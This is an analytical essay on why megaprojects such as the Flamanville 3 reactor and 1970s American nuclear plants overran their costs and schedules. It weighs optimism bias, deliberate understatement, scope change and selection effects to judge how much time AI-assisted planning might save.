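# Megaproject overruns as evidence about what abundant AI planning could speed up

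## Overruns, delays and the question about AI

Flamanville 3 is a nuclear reactor on France's Normandy coast. Its owner, the state-controlled utility Électricité de France (EDF), decided to build it in May 2006, expecting to connect it to the grid in mid-2012 at a construction cost of about €3.3 billion. EDF connected it on 21 December 2024. By then the construction cost had reached €13.2 billion in 2015 prices, and interest and other expenses brought the total to €20.4 billion, according to *La filière EPR* (2025), a report by the Cour des comptes, France's state audit office.

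Like reactors, tunnels, airports, chip factories and large software systems tend to finish late and over budget. All of these are called megaprojects. Flyvbjerg (2017), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a handbook on the subject, puts the usual threshold at a billion dollars. Such projects also take many years to design and build, and they involve public and private parties with conflicting interests. A reactor has an owner, designers, suppliers and their subcontractors, lenders, a safety regulator, a government and neighbours, and most of these parties can delay the others.

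How much of the twelve-year delay at Flamanville would have remained if every one of these parties had had unlimited competent planning? The question has become practical because of AI planning, in which AI systems do the forecasting, design, scheduling, procurement, coordination and paperwork while people still do the physical work. Some forecasts of very fast industrial growth rely on it. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect a first stage in which AI directs human workers, at a pace that depends partly on regulation and human adaptability. Past overruns could support or weaken such forecasts, depending on what caused them. AI planning could recover many of the lost years if most were due to bad design and poor coordination, but far fewer if the causes were scarce parts, unknown ground and missing permits.

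### Measuring an overrun

A cost overrun is the actual cost minus the forecast cost, usually as a percentage of the forecast:

overrun = (actual − forecast) ÷ forecast × 100%

A schedule overrun is the same sum with months in place of money. Percentages allow comparison between projects of different sizes and kinds (railways, for instance, run over by about twice as much as roads on average). But the result depends heavily on which forecast goes into the formula. That forecast is the baseline, and most projects have several. Take an invented railway tunnel that ends up costing €7.0 billion, with every figure in the same prices:

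| Baseline | Forecast at that point | Overrun |
|---|---|---|
| First public announcement | €2.8 billion | 150% |
| Decision to build | €4.0 billion | 75% |
| Signing of the main contracts | €5.0 billion | 40% |

A newspaper could report 150% and the contractors 40%, and neither would have made a mistake in arithmetic.

Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, measure overruns from the budget at the decision to build, because they want to know whether the people who approved a project had accurate information. Their critics Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui prefer the contract budget, which comes later and on average gives a smaller overrun. Flyvbjerg and colleagues accept that baseline for judging contractors. The earlier baseline is more useful for the question about AI, since a good deal of planning, including bad planning, happens before the contracts.

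Even that date can be hard to establish. EDF's board had already voted to launch the Flamanville reactor in June 2004, according to an earlier Cour des comptes report, also called *La filière EPR* (2020). Estimates can also change a lot before construction starts. EDF plans to build six reactors of a revised design, the EPR2, and construction is due to begin in 2027. The first official estimate was €51.7 billion. It rose to €67.4 billion in 2023 and to €72.8 billion in December 2025, all in 2020 prices, according to *Low electricity prices could impact EPR2 programme funding, France’s auditor warns* (2026), on the site nuclear-news. If the six reactors eventually cost €80 billion in those prices, the overrun will be 55% against the first estimate and 10% against the latest.

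Inflation also complicates measuring an overrun. Prices rise over a decade of building, so analysts use one of several price indices to convert each year's spending into the prices of a single base year. Suppose a project is estimated at €1.0 billion and spends €1.6 billion, on average eight years after the estimate. The real overrun is 37% with an index of general prices that rises 2% a year, but 17% with an index of construction prices that rises 4% a year. Chapman (2021), in *Inflation Shopping*, warns that people can pick whichever index produces the number they want.

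Sometimes the price conversion goes wrong. The table of Flamanville estimates that EDF supplied to the Cour des comptes lists the original estimate of €3.3 billion among figures in 2015 prices. A summary of an inquiry into the project, published by UARGA, an association of nuclear-industry retirees, gives the same figure in 2005 prices. The summary is probably right, because in 2020 the Cour des comptes described a construction cost of €12.4 billion as 3.3 times the original estimate, which implies a baseline of about €3.8 billion in 2015 prices. The final construction cost is about 250% over that baseline, compared with 300% over the figure in EDF's table.

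Cost totals also depend on whether they include interest. The overnight cost of a plant is what it would cost if its builders could finish it instantly, with no interest during construction. For Flamanville 3, EDF put the overnight cost at €15.6 billion in 2015 prices, including the owner's expenses and provisions, and financing at another €3.7 billion. The Cour des comptes reached a higher total of €20.4 billion by adding borrowing costs that EDF had left out and expenses from the first phase of operation, including a new lid for the reactor vessel. EDF scheduled that replacement for a shutdown of nearly a year starting in September 2026, as Boursorama reported in *Nucléaire : l'EPR de Flamanville à l'arrêt samedi pour sa première inspection approfondie* (2026), so whether the lid counts as a construction cost depends on when the plant is considered finished. The total for the two newest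 reactors at Plant Vogtle in Georgia also depends on what is included. They cost their owners $31 billion, or nearly $35 billion with the $3.7 billion that the original contractor paid the owners to leave the job, according to WABE's *A second new nuclear reactor is completed Georgia*.

Studies of cost overrun usually leave out interest, so they understate the cost of delay. If a builder spends €10 billion evenly over five years with money borrowed at 7%, interest adds about €1.9 billion by the end. If the same work takes ten years, interest adds about €4.3 billion, even though the overnight cost, which excludes interest, is unchanged.

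### Overrun and duration

An overrun measures the error in a forecast. Industrial growth depends on how long new capacity takes to start producing. Overruns and long durations are easy to confuse because they often appear together.

If an owner expects a factory to take five years to build and it takes ten, the schedule overrun is 100%. If the owner of an identical factory expects ten years and it takes ten, the overrun is zero, even though both factories took equally long to build. Perfect foresight would have eliminated the first owner's overrun without opening the factory any earlier.

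The same arithmetic applies to Flamanville 3, which EDF forecast would take 54 months from first concrete to commissioning. The first concrete was poured in December 2007, and the reactor reached the grid about 204 months later, an overrun of nearly 280%. The Cour des comptes pointed out that the median construction time for reactors worldwide had been 121 months in the late 1990s. If EDF had used that median as its forecast, the overrun would have been about 69%, but the reactor would still have taken about 204 months to reach the grid.

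Growth depends on how long construction takes, regardless of whether the builders predicted that time correctly. Suppose an economy can double its stock of factories in each round of building. After twenty years, it will have four times as many factories if each round takes ten years, and sixteen times as many if each takes five.

Forecasts can still affect a project's duration indirectly, by changing what people decide. An impossible schedule may push an owner to start building before the design is ready, and the Cour des comptes concluded that EDF's wish to go fast contributed to the delays at Flamanville. An honest forecast might have led EDF to finish the design first, choose a different reactor, or build nothing. Better forecasting may therefore save time on some projects, but a large overrun alone is not evidence that it would. To show that, one has to identify the decision that a better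 forecast would have changed and estimate how many months that decision added.

### The critical path

Saving time on a task does not necessarily save time on the project. Some tasks have to wait for others, and the longest chain of dependent tasks, called the critical path, sets the earliest possible finishing date. Here is an invented power station with five tasks:

| Task | Months | Can start |
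|---|---|---|
| Design the buildings | 12 | At once |
| Manufacture the turbine | 48 | At once |
| Lay the foundations | 12 | After the design |
| Put up the buildings | 26 | After the foundations |
| Install the turbine and test the plant | 12 | After the turbine and the buildings |

The chain through the buildings takes 12 + 12 + 26 + 12 = 62 months. The chain through the turbine takes 48 + 12 = 60 months. The station therefore opens after 62 months.

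If AI halves the design time from twelve months to six, the chain through the buildings shrinks to 56 months. But the turbine still arrives in month 48 and needs a year of installation and testing, so the station opens after 60 months, two months earlier than before. Even instant design would not make it open any sooner.

Better design can still save a lot of time. If half of the last task's twelve months goes on rework (tearing out and refitting pipes that clash, say), a design that avoids the rework saves six months at the end, where both chains meet, and the station opens after 56 months. Good design often saves time this way, in a later task that someone else carries out. Sometimes design is itself on the critical path. In late 2023 a review of the EPR2 found the design of three buildings in the nuclear part of the plant too immature to proceed, and the extra studies caused a delay that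 the Cour des comptes put at nine months. AI planning could plausibly have shortened that delay.

### Four kinds of cause

What AI planning would have changed in a project depends on what kind of problem delayed it. For this purpose, it is enough to distinguish four kinds.

A planning error is a mistake in forecasting, design, sequencing or coordination that competent work with the available information would have avoided. EDF signed the main contracts for Flamanville 3 when only 10% to 40% of the necessary studies were complete, according to the Cour des comptes, and the specifications then changed during construction.

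An information gap is a fact that nobody knew and that only measurement, testing or building would reveal. The two reactors at Taishan in China, which are the same type as Flamanville 3, started up in 2018 and 2019. Marked wear in the grids of some fuel assemblies, the bundles of rods that hold the uranium, became apparent only once the reactors were operating.

Materials, machines, space and the number of skilled workers set physical limits. The French nuclear industry has about 200,000 jobs and, according to projections cited by the Cour des comptes, will need another 100,000 by 2033 to carry out the country's reactor programme. A better schedule makes fuller use of existing welders but does not quickly increase the number of experienced ones.

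The fourth kind, human decision or consent, is delay that comes from what owners, contractors, regulators, funders or residents want, permit or pay for. Between 2015 and 2019, EDF tried to persuade the French nuclear safety authority to accept departures from the technical requirements at Flamanville. The Cour des comptes found that this effort led work to stop and raised the cost.

This sorting is meant to help answer the question about AI and is not a standard scheme. The research literature has finer schemes (a review that Chapman cites lists 18 categories of cause), but they do not separate the causes that thinking could fix from those it could not. Real delays also combine several kinds of cause. The dispute with the safety authority concerned welds, among other things. EDF had chosen an exceptionally strict standard for them, its contractors failed to meet it, and EDF then spent years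 defending the result. This was partly a planning error, partly a shortage of skill and partly a decision by the owner, so dividing the lost months among them requires judgement.

AI could also help with some problems that planning error did not cause. For example, a planner can order test drilling earlier, or redesign a part so that more factories can make it. AI could not do the same for non-cognitive bottlenecks, which are constraints that more or better thinking would not remove within the life of the project. Whether an information gap, a physical limit or a refusal of consent is such a bottleneck depends on how early somebody could have acted and what the alternatives were.

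### Planning for one party or for all

The effect of AI planning also depends on who has it. If only EDF had had it in 2004, the company could have completed far more of the design before signing contracts. EDF could also have used it to check whether 54 months was realistic, but the evidence that it wasn't was already available, and ignorance does not fully explain the choice. Areva, a rival French state-owned company, had promised a Finnish customer a reactor of the same type in 48 months. The Cour des comptes linked EDF's figure to a wish not to look much slower than Areva, and to the aim of convincing the government and the public that a series of reactors could follow from 2015. An owner in that position might use AI to make a more persuasive case for the same 54 months.

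That would have been harder if every party had been able to plan well. The ministries responsible for EDF did not do their own analysis of the consequences of the project's successive problems; with competent planning, they could have checked the schedule in an afternoon. Suppliers bid on the basis of studies too incomplete for them to judge the risks, and eleven of the twelve main contracts later grew by 100% to 700%. Better-informed suppliers might have asked for more of that money at the start, or refused to bid until the design was further along.

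But good planning alone would not have given the parties the same goals. A contractor with AI planning can document more claims for extra payment, and an opponent of the project can file more detailed objections. In the dispute over the welds, abundant planning might have let EDF see early that the safety authority would refuse, and start repairs years sooner. It might equally have given EDF enough technical arguments to continue the dispute for four more years.

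## The statistical record and the dispute over its causes

Flamanville 3 is a single, extreme case. Statistics on many projects show how large overruns usually are, and researchers have used them to argue about whether the low forecasts were honest. The most widely quoted figures come from planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg and his co-authors, first at Aalborg University and later at Oxford.

### How large and how common

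Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, compared forecast and actual construction costs for 258 roads, railways, bridges and tunnels in 20 countries. They used the forecast made at the time of the decision to build and adjusted for inflation. Actual costs exceeded the forecast in 86% of the projects, and the average overrun across the whole sample was 28%. Overruns averaged 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. Most of the projects were not megaprojects, since the average cost was about $350 million.

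The projects opened between 1927 and 1998, and Flyvbjerg and his co-authors concluded that forecasts had not improved in seventy years. The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the evidence for the average overrun. The researchers knew the year of the decision for only 111 projects, and found no statistically significant trend among them. But overruns varied widely, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points. If 111 such projects were split into an older and a newer half, the two averages would typically differ by about 7 points by chance alone, so a test would usually miss an improvement of 10 points, which is over a third of the average overrun. A second test, on 246 projects dated by completion, had about an even chance of detecting an improvement of that size, and it also found no trend. A dramatic improvement is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is possible.

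The database has since grown. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, give cost figures for 11,011 projects of 23 types, again using the forecast at the final decision to invest. Twelve of the types are:

| Project type | Projects | Average overrun | Share with an overrun above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% |
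| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Fossil-fuel power | 136 | 18% | 15% |
| Mining | 886 | 27% | 17% |
| Tunnels | 69 | 36% | 28% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| Buildings | 186 | 58% | 28% |
| IT | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 75% | 37% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% |

About half of the 5,596 projects went over budget, compared with 86% in 2002. Part of the difference probably comes from the mix of projects, because nearly half of the newer ones are IT systems. Results also vary widely by project type. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (2024) reports that 61% of solar projects came in on or under budget, compared with 10% to 60% for most other types and none of the Olympic Games.

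Flyvbjerg's usual figures for megaprojects are that about one in ten finishes on budget, one in ten finishes on schedule, and one in ten delivers the promised benefits. *A Hetero-functional Graph Theory Perspective of Engineering Management of Mega-Projects* (2025) repeats his calculation that roughly one in a thousand achieves all three. The true share should be higher, because the calculation treats the three successes as independent, but delay costs money, so a project that finishes on schedule is more likely to finish on budget. The same paper gives a failure rate of 99.5%, which implies five successes in a thousand.

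The average overrun understates how bad the worst cases are. IT projects exceed their cost forecasts by 73% on average, even though fewer than one in five runs over by more than half, so a minority with very large overruns must account for most of the total. Statisticians call this a fat tail. Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted a curve to the combined overruns of 19 project types, leaving out solar, wind, pipelines and electricity transmission, which consist largely of repeated units. On that curve, for every 100 projects that cost more than twice their forecast, about 51 cost more than four times their forecast. For the four excluded types, the number is about 16. The curve for the 19 types falls so slowly that it has no finite average. Real projects have finite costs, and combining roads with nuclear waste stores makes the curve's exact shape hard to interpret, but an owner who sets aside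 the average overrun as a reserve can still fall far short.

### Optimism and deception

Flyvbjerg and his co-authors attribute overruns to optimism bias and strategic misrepresentation by forecasters. Optimism bias is an unintended tendency to forecast lower costs and shorter schedules than experience supports. Strategic misrepresentation is deliberate understatement to win approval or a contract. The difference matters for AI planning because forecasters may welcome a better forecast if their errors are unintended, but will not if they are understating on purpose.

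The clearest evidence for optimism as a cause of overruns comes from people who had no reason to deceive anyone. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) describes an experiment in which psychology students predicted when they would finish their theses. They took 55 days on average, 22 more than they had predicted. People also stay too close to the first number they see. In another experiment, experienced estate agents inspected a house after reading a sales booklet with a randomly altered asking price. The price shifted their valuations, though they insisted it had not. The first plan for a construction project can shift every later estimate in the same way.

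Industrial evidence supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied 44 chemical plants that used new processes, built by firms such as 3M and Texaco. On average, the plants cost more than twice their initial estimates. Managers kept underestimating costs at each later stage, even after construction had begun. The firms were spending their own money, so they were unlikely to be deceiving an outside funder. But the plants were the first of their kind, so some of the error must have been due to facts nobody knew.

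A forecaster can also go wrong by assuming that everything will go according to plan, a habit common enough that the World Bank named it the EGAP principle. Suppose ten things could go wrong on a project, each with an independent 20% chance and each adding 5% to the cost. If the forecaster leaves them all out because each is unlikely, the forecast will be too low 89% of the time, and the cost will average 10% above it. The prospectus for the Channel Tunnel allowed 10% for unforeseen circumstances, and the tunnel cost about twice its forecast.

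The main evidence for deception is testimony. The American planning scholar Martin Wachs interviewed people who had worked on public transport forecasts. One planner admitted repeatedly lowering the cost estimates and raising the passenger forecasts to please a local politician who wanted a federal grant. Interviews in later research by Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi produced similar accounts. Flyvbjerg and colleagues quote one planner as saying, "You will often as a planner know the real costs." In Sydney, the premier of New South Wales published a low budget for the Opera House and had construction started before the drawings were finished. He told his staff to make enough progress that no successor could stop the project. The building cost 102 million Australian dollars instead of seven million.

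Such testimony proves that deception happens, but not how much of the average overrun deception causes. Wachs himself called most of his evidence circumstantial. In 2002 Flyvbjerg and colleagues nevertheless concluded that lying was the best explanation. They argued that honest errors would overestimate costs about as often as they underestimated them, and that a whole profession could not go seventy years without learning to correct its over-optimism. The argument about learning is weak, because a planner whose projects each take ten years has few chances to learn and has often changed jobs before the final cost is known. Flyvbjerg later gave optimism a larger role, and by 2009 he and his co-authors were treating delusion and deception as complementary explanations.

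### Reference class forecasting

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was once on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members estimated that the work would take 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the team's most experienced member how long similar teams had taken. He recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had all taken at least seven years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

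Reference class forecasting turns that question into a procedure. Instead of trying to predict what will go wrong, the forecaster looks up how similar projects turned out. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, illustrates it with a tram line planned for Edinburgh, for which the promoter had estimated a base cost of £255 million:

1. Choose a class of comparable finished projects. The British government's guidance, which Flyvbjerg helped to write, put trams in a class with other railways, and its data covered 46 rail projects.
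2. Find the distribution of their overruns. Half of the rail projects had stayed within 40% of their forecasts, and four in five had stayed within 57%.
3. Decide how much risk of an overrun is acceptable, and raise the estimate accordingly. For an even chance of staying within budget, the tram needed £255 million × 1.40 = £357 million. For an 80% chance it needed £255 million × 1.57 = £400 million.

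The promoter had added only 25%, for a total of about £320 million. A government that funds many projects can use the lower uplift because savings on some will offset overruns on others, but a city building a single tram line can't offset an overrun this way.

The Edinburgh tram cost more than its reference class forecast, and critics counted that as a failure of the method. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answered that a budget with an 80% chance of holding should be exceeded one time in five, and that the planners had gone back to conventional estimates. Both replies are reasonable, but they mean that a single project cannot test the method. For better evidence, Flyvbjerg and colleagues point to about a dozen independent evaluations. In one, Batselier and Vanhoucke compared methods on data from real construction projects and found reference class forecasting the most accurate for both cost and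 time.

The method has limits even when forecasters are honest. It needs data from past projects, and *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) describes cost analysts who want to use it for fusion power stations, although there is no fleet of finished stations to compare with. A larger budget can also weaken cost control, since contractors may regard the reserve as theirs to spend. When forecasters understate costs deliberately, Flyvbjerg expects little demand for accurate forecasts. A city that corrects its estimate while its rivals don't may lose the grant. He therefore wants independent reviews and penalties for misleading forecasts alongside the method.

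### The technical explanation

Many construction researchers think this account wrongly blames forecasters for problems that arise during projects. In 2018 Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui called the behavioural findings "fake news". They argue that costs rise mainly because a project's scope changes and because complex work brings problems that forecasters cannot include in an early estimate.

A project's scope can change greatly between the first estimate and the start of work. *Rethinking the Study of Cost Overruns* (Andalib and Mills, 2026) cites a study of 12 Norwegian projects with exceptionally large overruns. Their costs grew on average by about 350% before construction and about 45% during it. One began as the upgrade of an old ski jump and ended as two new hills and a large arena. The added cost of such a change is weak evidence about the skill or honesty of whoever estimated the original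 project. Rework also supports the technical case, because when a drawing changes after the concrete has set, the builder pays for the same wall twice, whatever the original forecaster believed.

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui also objected to the statistics. They preferred the contract budget as a baseline and considered the 258 projects unrepresentative and too few. They thought reference class forecasting oversimplified reality by applying a lump-sum uplift for all uncertainties, and that more detailed information would produce better estimates.

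Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that they had said in 2002 that the sample was probably unrepresentative. They expected overruns outside it to be even larger, since well-run projects keep better records. They argued that scope changes, bad weather and difficult geology do cause overruns, but the root cause is that planners know such things happen and still allow too little for them.

On baselines, each side is right about its own question. On sampling, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui were wrong to demand a larger sample because the population is large, just as an opinion poll in the United States needs no more respondents than one in Iceland. But the reply goes too far when it treats statistical significance as settling whether the sample is big enough for the claim. Significance deals with chance and can't correct for bias in which projects left usable records. Auditors write a great deal about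 scandals, so the sample could also overstate overruns. The reply's main evidence against that is a set of Swedish road projects with larger overruns than the other roads in the sample. Outsiders cannot easily check the data, because many owners supplied it under non-disclosure agreements.

The criticism doesn't overturn the finding that overruns are common, but the rate is not always "nine out of ten". An earlier study by Love himself found overruns on 55 of 58 Australian transport projects, even when measured from the contract budget. The Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, found them on 65% of the 51 projects it researched by hand and on 34% of 542 projects in a consultancy's database. The 34% figure is probably too low, because the institute had excluded 56 projects with especially large overruns.

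The argument about root causes is harder to settle, partly because the two sides are explaining different things. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors are right that if planners know railways usually cost 40% more than forecast, a forecast that leaves out the 40% is faulty, whatever problems later cause the overrun. But an honest forecast would not have kept the tunnel dry or stopped the client from asking for an arena. Explaining why the work took so long requires looking at the causes that Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui emphasise.

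Their faith in detailed estimating also deserves more credit than it got. Sweden requires government approval at three successive stages of a transport project, and estimates at the last stage have typically come close to the final cost, according to Andalib and Mills. In Norway, final costs have been slightly below budget. Reviewers there check the estimates before approval. Estimators split the cost into 8 to 12 categories, give each a low, likely and high value, and then work on whichever contributes most to the uncertainty. Some of this accuracy may come from setting the baseline late, after most of the cost growth has happened. Even so, such accuracy is hard to reconcile with the idea that the cost of public projects will always be underestimated.

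### Overruns from honest estimates

The claim that honest errors would fall equally on both sides of the true cost holds for all the projects considered, but overrun statistics cover only those that were built. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) showed in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* that choosing between projects is enough to produce an average overrun, even if every estimator is unbiased.

Suppose an owner has ten options that would each truly cost 100. The estimates are honest but imprecise, with errors that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20. The owner picks the lowest estimate. On average, the lowest of ten such estimates is about 1.54 standard deviations below the truth, so the winning estimate is about 69. The project then costs 100, an overrun of about 45% on that figure. The effect shrinks when there are fewer options or the estimates are better:

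| Options considered | Overrun with an error of 20 | Overrun with an error of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 13% | 3% |
| 5 | 30% | 6% |
| 10 | 45% | 8% |

Eliasson and Fosgerau prove a more general version. Let X be a project's true payoff and Y the forecast, with an average error of zero over all candidates, so that E(Y − X) = 0. If a higher forecast makes approval more likely, then E(Y − X | approved) > 0, and this gap grows as the standard for approval rises. They also ran a simulation with 461 proposed Swedish road and rail projects. They treated the listed costs and benefits as the true values, added random errors, and selected the 100 projects with the best apparent ratio of benefits to costs. The selected projects went over budget and fell short on benefits, but they were much better than projects picked at random.

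Choosing the lowest of several honest estimates can produce results like the headline results of 2002. With three equally costly options, the lowest estimate will be too low 87.5% of the time, and with a standard deviation of 26 the average overrun is 28%. The frequency and average size of the overruns reported in 2002 are therefore not proof of lying. But the calculation doesn't show that selection caused the overruns in the sample, and Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that deception occurs.

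Estimates made after a project is chosen help to separate the explanations. If selection were the only problem, a fresh, independent estimate made at that point would be right on average, and later estimates would stop drifting upwards. At the chemical plants RAND studied, the estimates stayed too low stage after stage, which fits optimism anchored to the original plan better than it fits selection.

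### What each explanation implies for AI planning

If optimism is the main cause, AI planning should produce much better forecasts. An AI system could collect the records of comparable projects, build the distribution of their overruns and add the uplift to the estimate in minutes. The difficulty would be getting people to act on the result. Kahneman's team continued with its project even after one of its own members had supplied the relevant facts.

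Selection error should shrink as well. If better analysis cut the estimating error from 20 to 5, the overrun in the example with ten options would fall from about 45% to 8%. The owner would still pay 100, because all the options cost the same. If their costs differed, better estimates would save money by identifying the cheaper ones. But abundant planning might also increase the number of options. With 1,000 designs and independent errors of 5, the lowest estimate would be about 84, and the overrun would rise back to 19%. A competent planner would correct for this. Adding the same percentage to every estimate would make the total budget more realistic, but it would not change which project is chosen.

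Promoters would still have a reason to understate costs. Those who know that a ministry will add 40% to their estimates can submit lower ones. If both sides used AI planning, the outcome would depend on whether officials want the true number and whether anyone is penalized for a false one.

Only if the technical explanation is right could AI planning directly save a lot of construction time. It could find clashing pipes before anyone installs them, or notice that an estimate leaves out an access road, but it could not stop an owner from changing the brief. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui expected a similar benefit from building information modelling, in which designers share a detailed digital model of the structure. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answered that the technique had existed for 25 years with generally disappointing results. That precedent should lower expectations somewhat. However, people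 still had to supply the model with correct information and resolve the conflicts it exposed, and AI planning could take over much of that work.

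## American reactors redesigned during construction in the 1970s and 1980s

Rework and changes of scope, the causes that Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui emphasise, were unusually severe at American nuclear plants in the 1970s and 1980s. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) cites a government survey in which plants begun after 1970 exceeded their forecast overnight cost by 241% on average. Federal regulators kept tightening safety requirements during those years and applied many of the new ones to plants already under construction, a process known as regulatory ratcheting.

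### From a new rule to an idle crew

An American utility needed a construction permit to build a reactor and, usually several years later, an operating licence to run it. The Atomic Energy Commission issued both until 1975, when the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over its regulatory work. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, found in *Process for Backfitting Changes in Nuclear Plants Has Improved* (1985) that NRC staff judged applications for operating licences by their latest guidance, although utilities had designed their plants to meet the guidance in force when they got their construction permits. The guidance was not legally binding, but arguing with the staff could delay a finished plant, so utilities usually found it cheaper to comply.

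Suppose new guidance calls for two sets of safety cables to run further apart, so that one fire cannot destroy both. Engineers have to reroute one set. If the new route crosses an existing wall, a crew cuts an opening, and the engineers check whether the wall would still survive an earthquake. If a pipe is in the way, the crew removes it and designers reroute it, which may affect its supports and the equipment beside it. Inspectors then examine the new work and its records. Electricians scheduled to work in that room go elsewhere or wait.

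Meanwhile the utility pays interest on everything it has spent so far. Interest made up about 65% of the total cost of plants begun in the mid-1970s, up from about 35% for plants begun a decade earlier, according to Eash-Gates and colleagues.

Small corrections were slow too. *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), from the think tank Institute for Progress, reproduces a description of work at the Diablo Canyon plant in California that the analyst Charles Komanoff collected. When two components clashed, workers had to record the clash, refer it to an engineer and wait for an approved drawing, whereas workers at a conventional power station would have adjusted one of the components themselves. The process took days or weeks, and it happened thousands of times. Each time, the crew moved to another job and came back later.

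### Diablo Canyon

The utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) expected to open the first of Diablo Canyon's two reactors in May 1972 and the second in 1974, for about $320 million in all. They opened in May 1985 and March 1986 and cost $5.5 billion, about seventeen times the forecast without adjusting for inflation. The California Public Utilities Commission, the state body that sets electricity prices, recorded what happened in the intervening years in *Decision 88-12-083* (1988).

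PG&E's geologists studied the site from 1965 and found no active fault beneath it, but the company did not survey offshore. It designed the plant for an earthquake of magnitude 6.75 and began building in June 1968. Two Shell geologists looking for oil had meanwhile found a fault a few miles out to sea. A description of the fault appeared in January 1971, and one of PG&E's consultants noticed it in October 1972. Local opponents had already argued in 1970 that a fault lay offshore, and a licensing appeal board had dismissed their evidence as speculative.

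PG&E at first maintained that its design was adequate. In 1976 the US Geological Survey concluded that the plant should be able to survive a magnitude 7.5 earthquake, and the NRC told PG&E to redesign it for ground acceleration of 0.75g, nearly twice the original 0.4g. PG&E, the NRC and the NRC's advisory committee took until July 1978 to agree on how to judge whether the existing buildings were strong enough. The modifications went on until 1981.

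Diablo Canyon's first reactor was essentially complete in March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down. The NRC stopped issuing operating licences and drew up new requirements. PG&E asked the NRC to treat Diablo Canyon as finished so that the requirements would not delay its opening, but the NRC refused. Opponents of the plant won further hearings.

PG&E finally got a licence for low-power tests on 22 September 1981. The same day, one of its engineers reported a suspected error in the seismic analysis. PG&E had sent its consultants unlabelled drawings of the second reactor. The consultants recognised which reactor it was, but they thought both faced the same way, when they were mirror images, and labelled their results as applying to the first. PG&E then flipped the results to get figures for the second, so both sets were wrong. Reviewers found further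 errors, some dating from the original design. In November the NRC suspended the licence and ordered an independent check of all the safety-related design work.

The delay to the first reactor divides roughly as follows:

| Period | Months | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 1972 to March 1979 | 83 | Construction, discovery of the fault, seismic redesign |
| March 1979 to September 1981 | 30 | New requirements, hearings, last seismic modifications |
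| September 1981 to May 1985 | 43 | Mirror-image error, design review, testing |

More than half of the delay had built up before the Three Mile Island accident. The commission attributes a two-year licensing delay to the modifications that followed the accident, but the seismic work also lasted until 1981, so eliminating only the modifications or only the seismic work might have saved little time.

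Missing the fault was due to an information gap that a survey ship could have closed before construction. The mirror-image error was a simple planning error, and software that compared the drawings with the site plan would probably have caught it. The commission's staff put most of the blame on PG&E. They argued that the company had spent only $1.1 billion of the $5.5 billion prudently, and called the mirror-image mistake "part of a pervasive pattern of errors", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *PUC Staff Wants PG&E to Pay for 80% of Diablo*. PG&E disagreed, and after four years of trial preparation the parties settled on terms that the staff valued at about $2 billion in disallowed costs. On Long Island, regulators barred the owner of the Shoreham plant from charging customers for $1.35 billion in costs that they attributed to mismanagement, according to the Christian Science Monitor's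 *$1.35 billion penalty sends jolt through nuclear-power industry*.

### Before and after Three Mile Island

As at Diablo Canyon, much of the escalation nationally came before the accident. Komanoff counted 21 regulatory guides on acceptable design and construction in 1971 and 143 in 1978. He also cited an estimate by the Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry body, that changes during the 1970s doubled the materials, equipment and labour needed per unit of capacity and tripled the design effort. A 1971 court ruling about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland also required a full environmental review for every plant.

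Regulation was one of several pressures in those years. The Atomic Energy Commission attributed the rising costs of 1973 to licensing delays and changes in regulatory procedure, but also to late equipment, a shortage of skilled workers, falling productivity on site and inflation, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 5*.

After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC did not fully lift its moratorium on operating licences until February 1980. Its new requirements for utilities included building emergency centres and installing equipment that could analyse the reactor's cooling water within an hour of an accident. The Institute for Progress estimates that the changes added about 10% to a new plant's labour costs and 15% to its materials costs. The disruption on site may have mattered more. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that the amount of steel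 and concrete workers installed per hour fell steeply between 1979 and 1980.

GAO's figures for plants already in operation also suggest that the Three Mile Island accident accelerated an existing trend. By the end of 1982, utilities had spent an average of $57.7 million on NRC-required changes at each of 35 plants. Only $14.9 million of that was related to the accident. But the utilities expected to spend another $37 million per plant, and the accident could have affected half-built plants quite differently from running ones.

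### Later plants cost more

Builders usually expect a design to get cheaper with repetition. The learning rate measures this as the percentage by which cost falls each time cumulative capacity doubles. Industry guidelines for new reactor designs have assumed a rate of about 6%. Eash-Gates and colleagues estimated a rate of −115% for 107 American plants, which means that overnight cost (construction cost excluding interest) rose to 2.15 times its previous level with each doubling. After three doublings, a cost of 100 would fall to about 83 at the 6% rate but rise to about 994 at the −115% rate.

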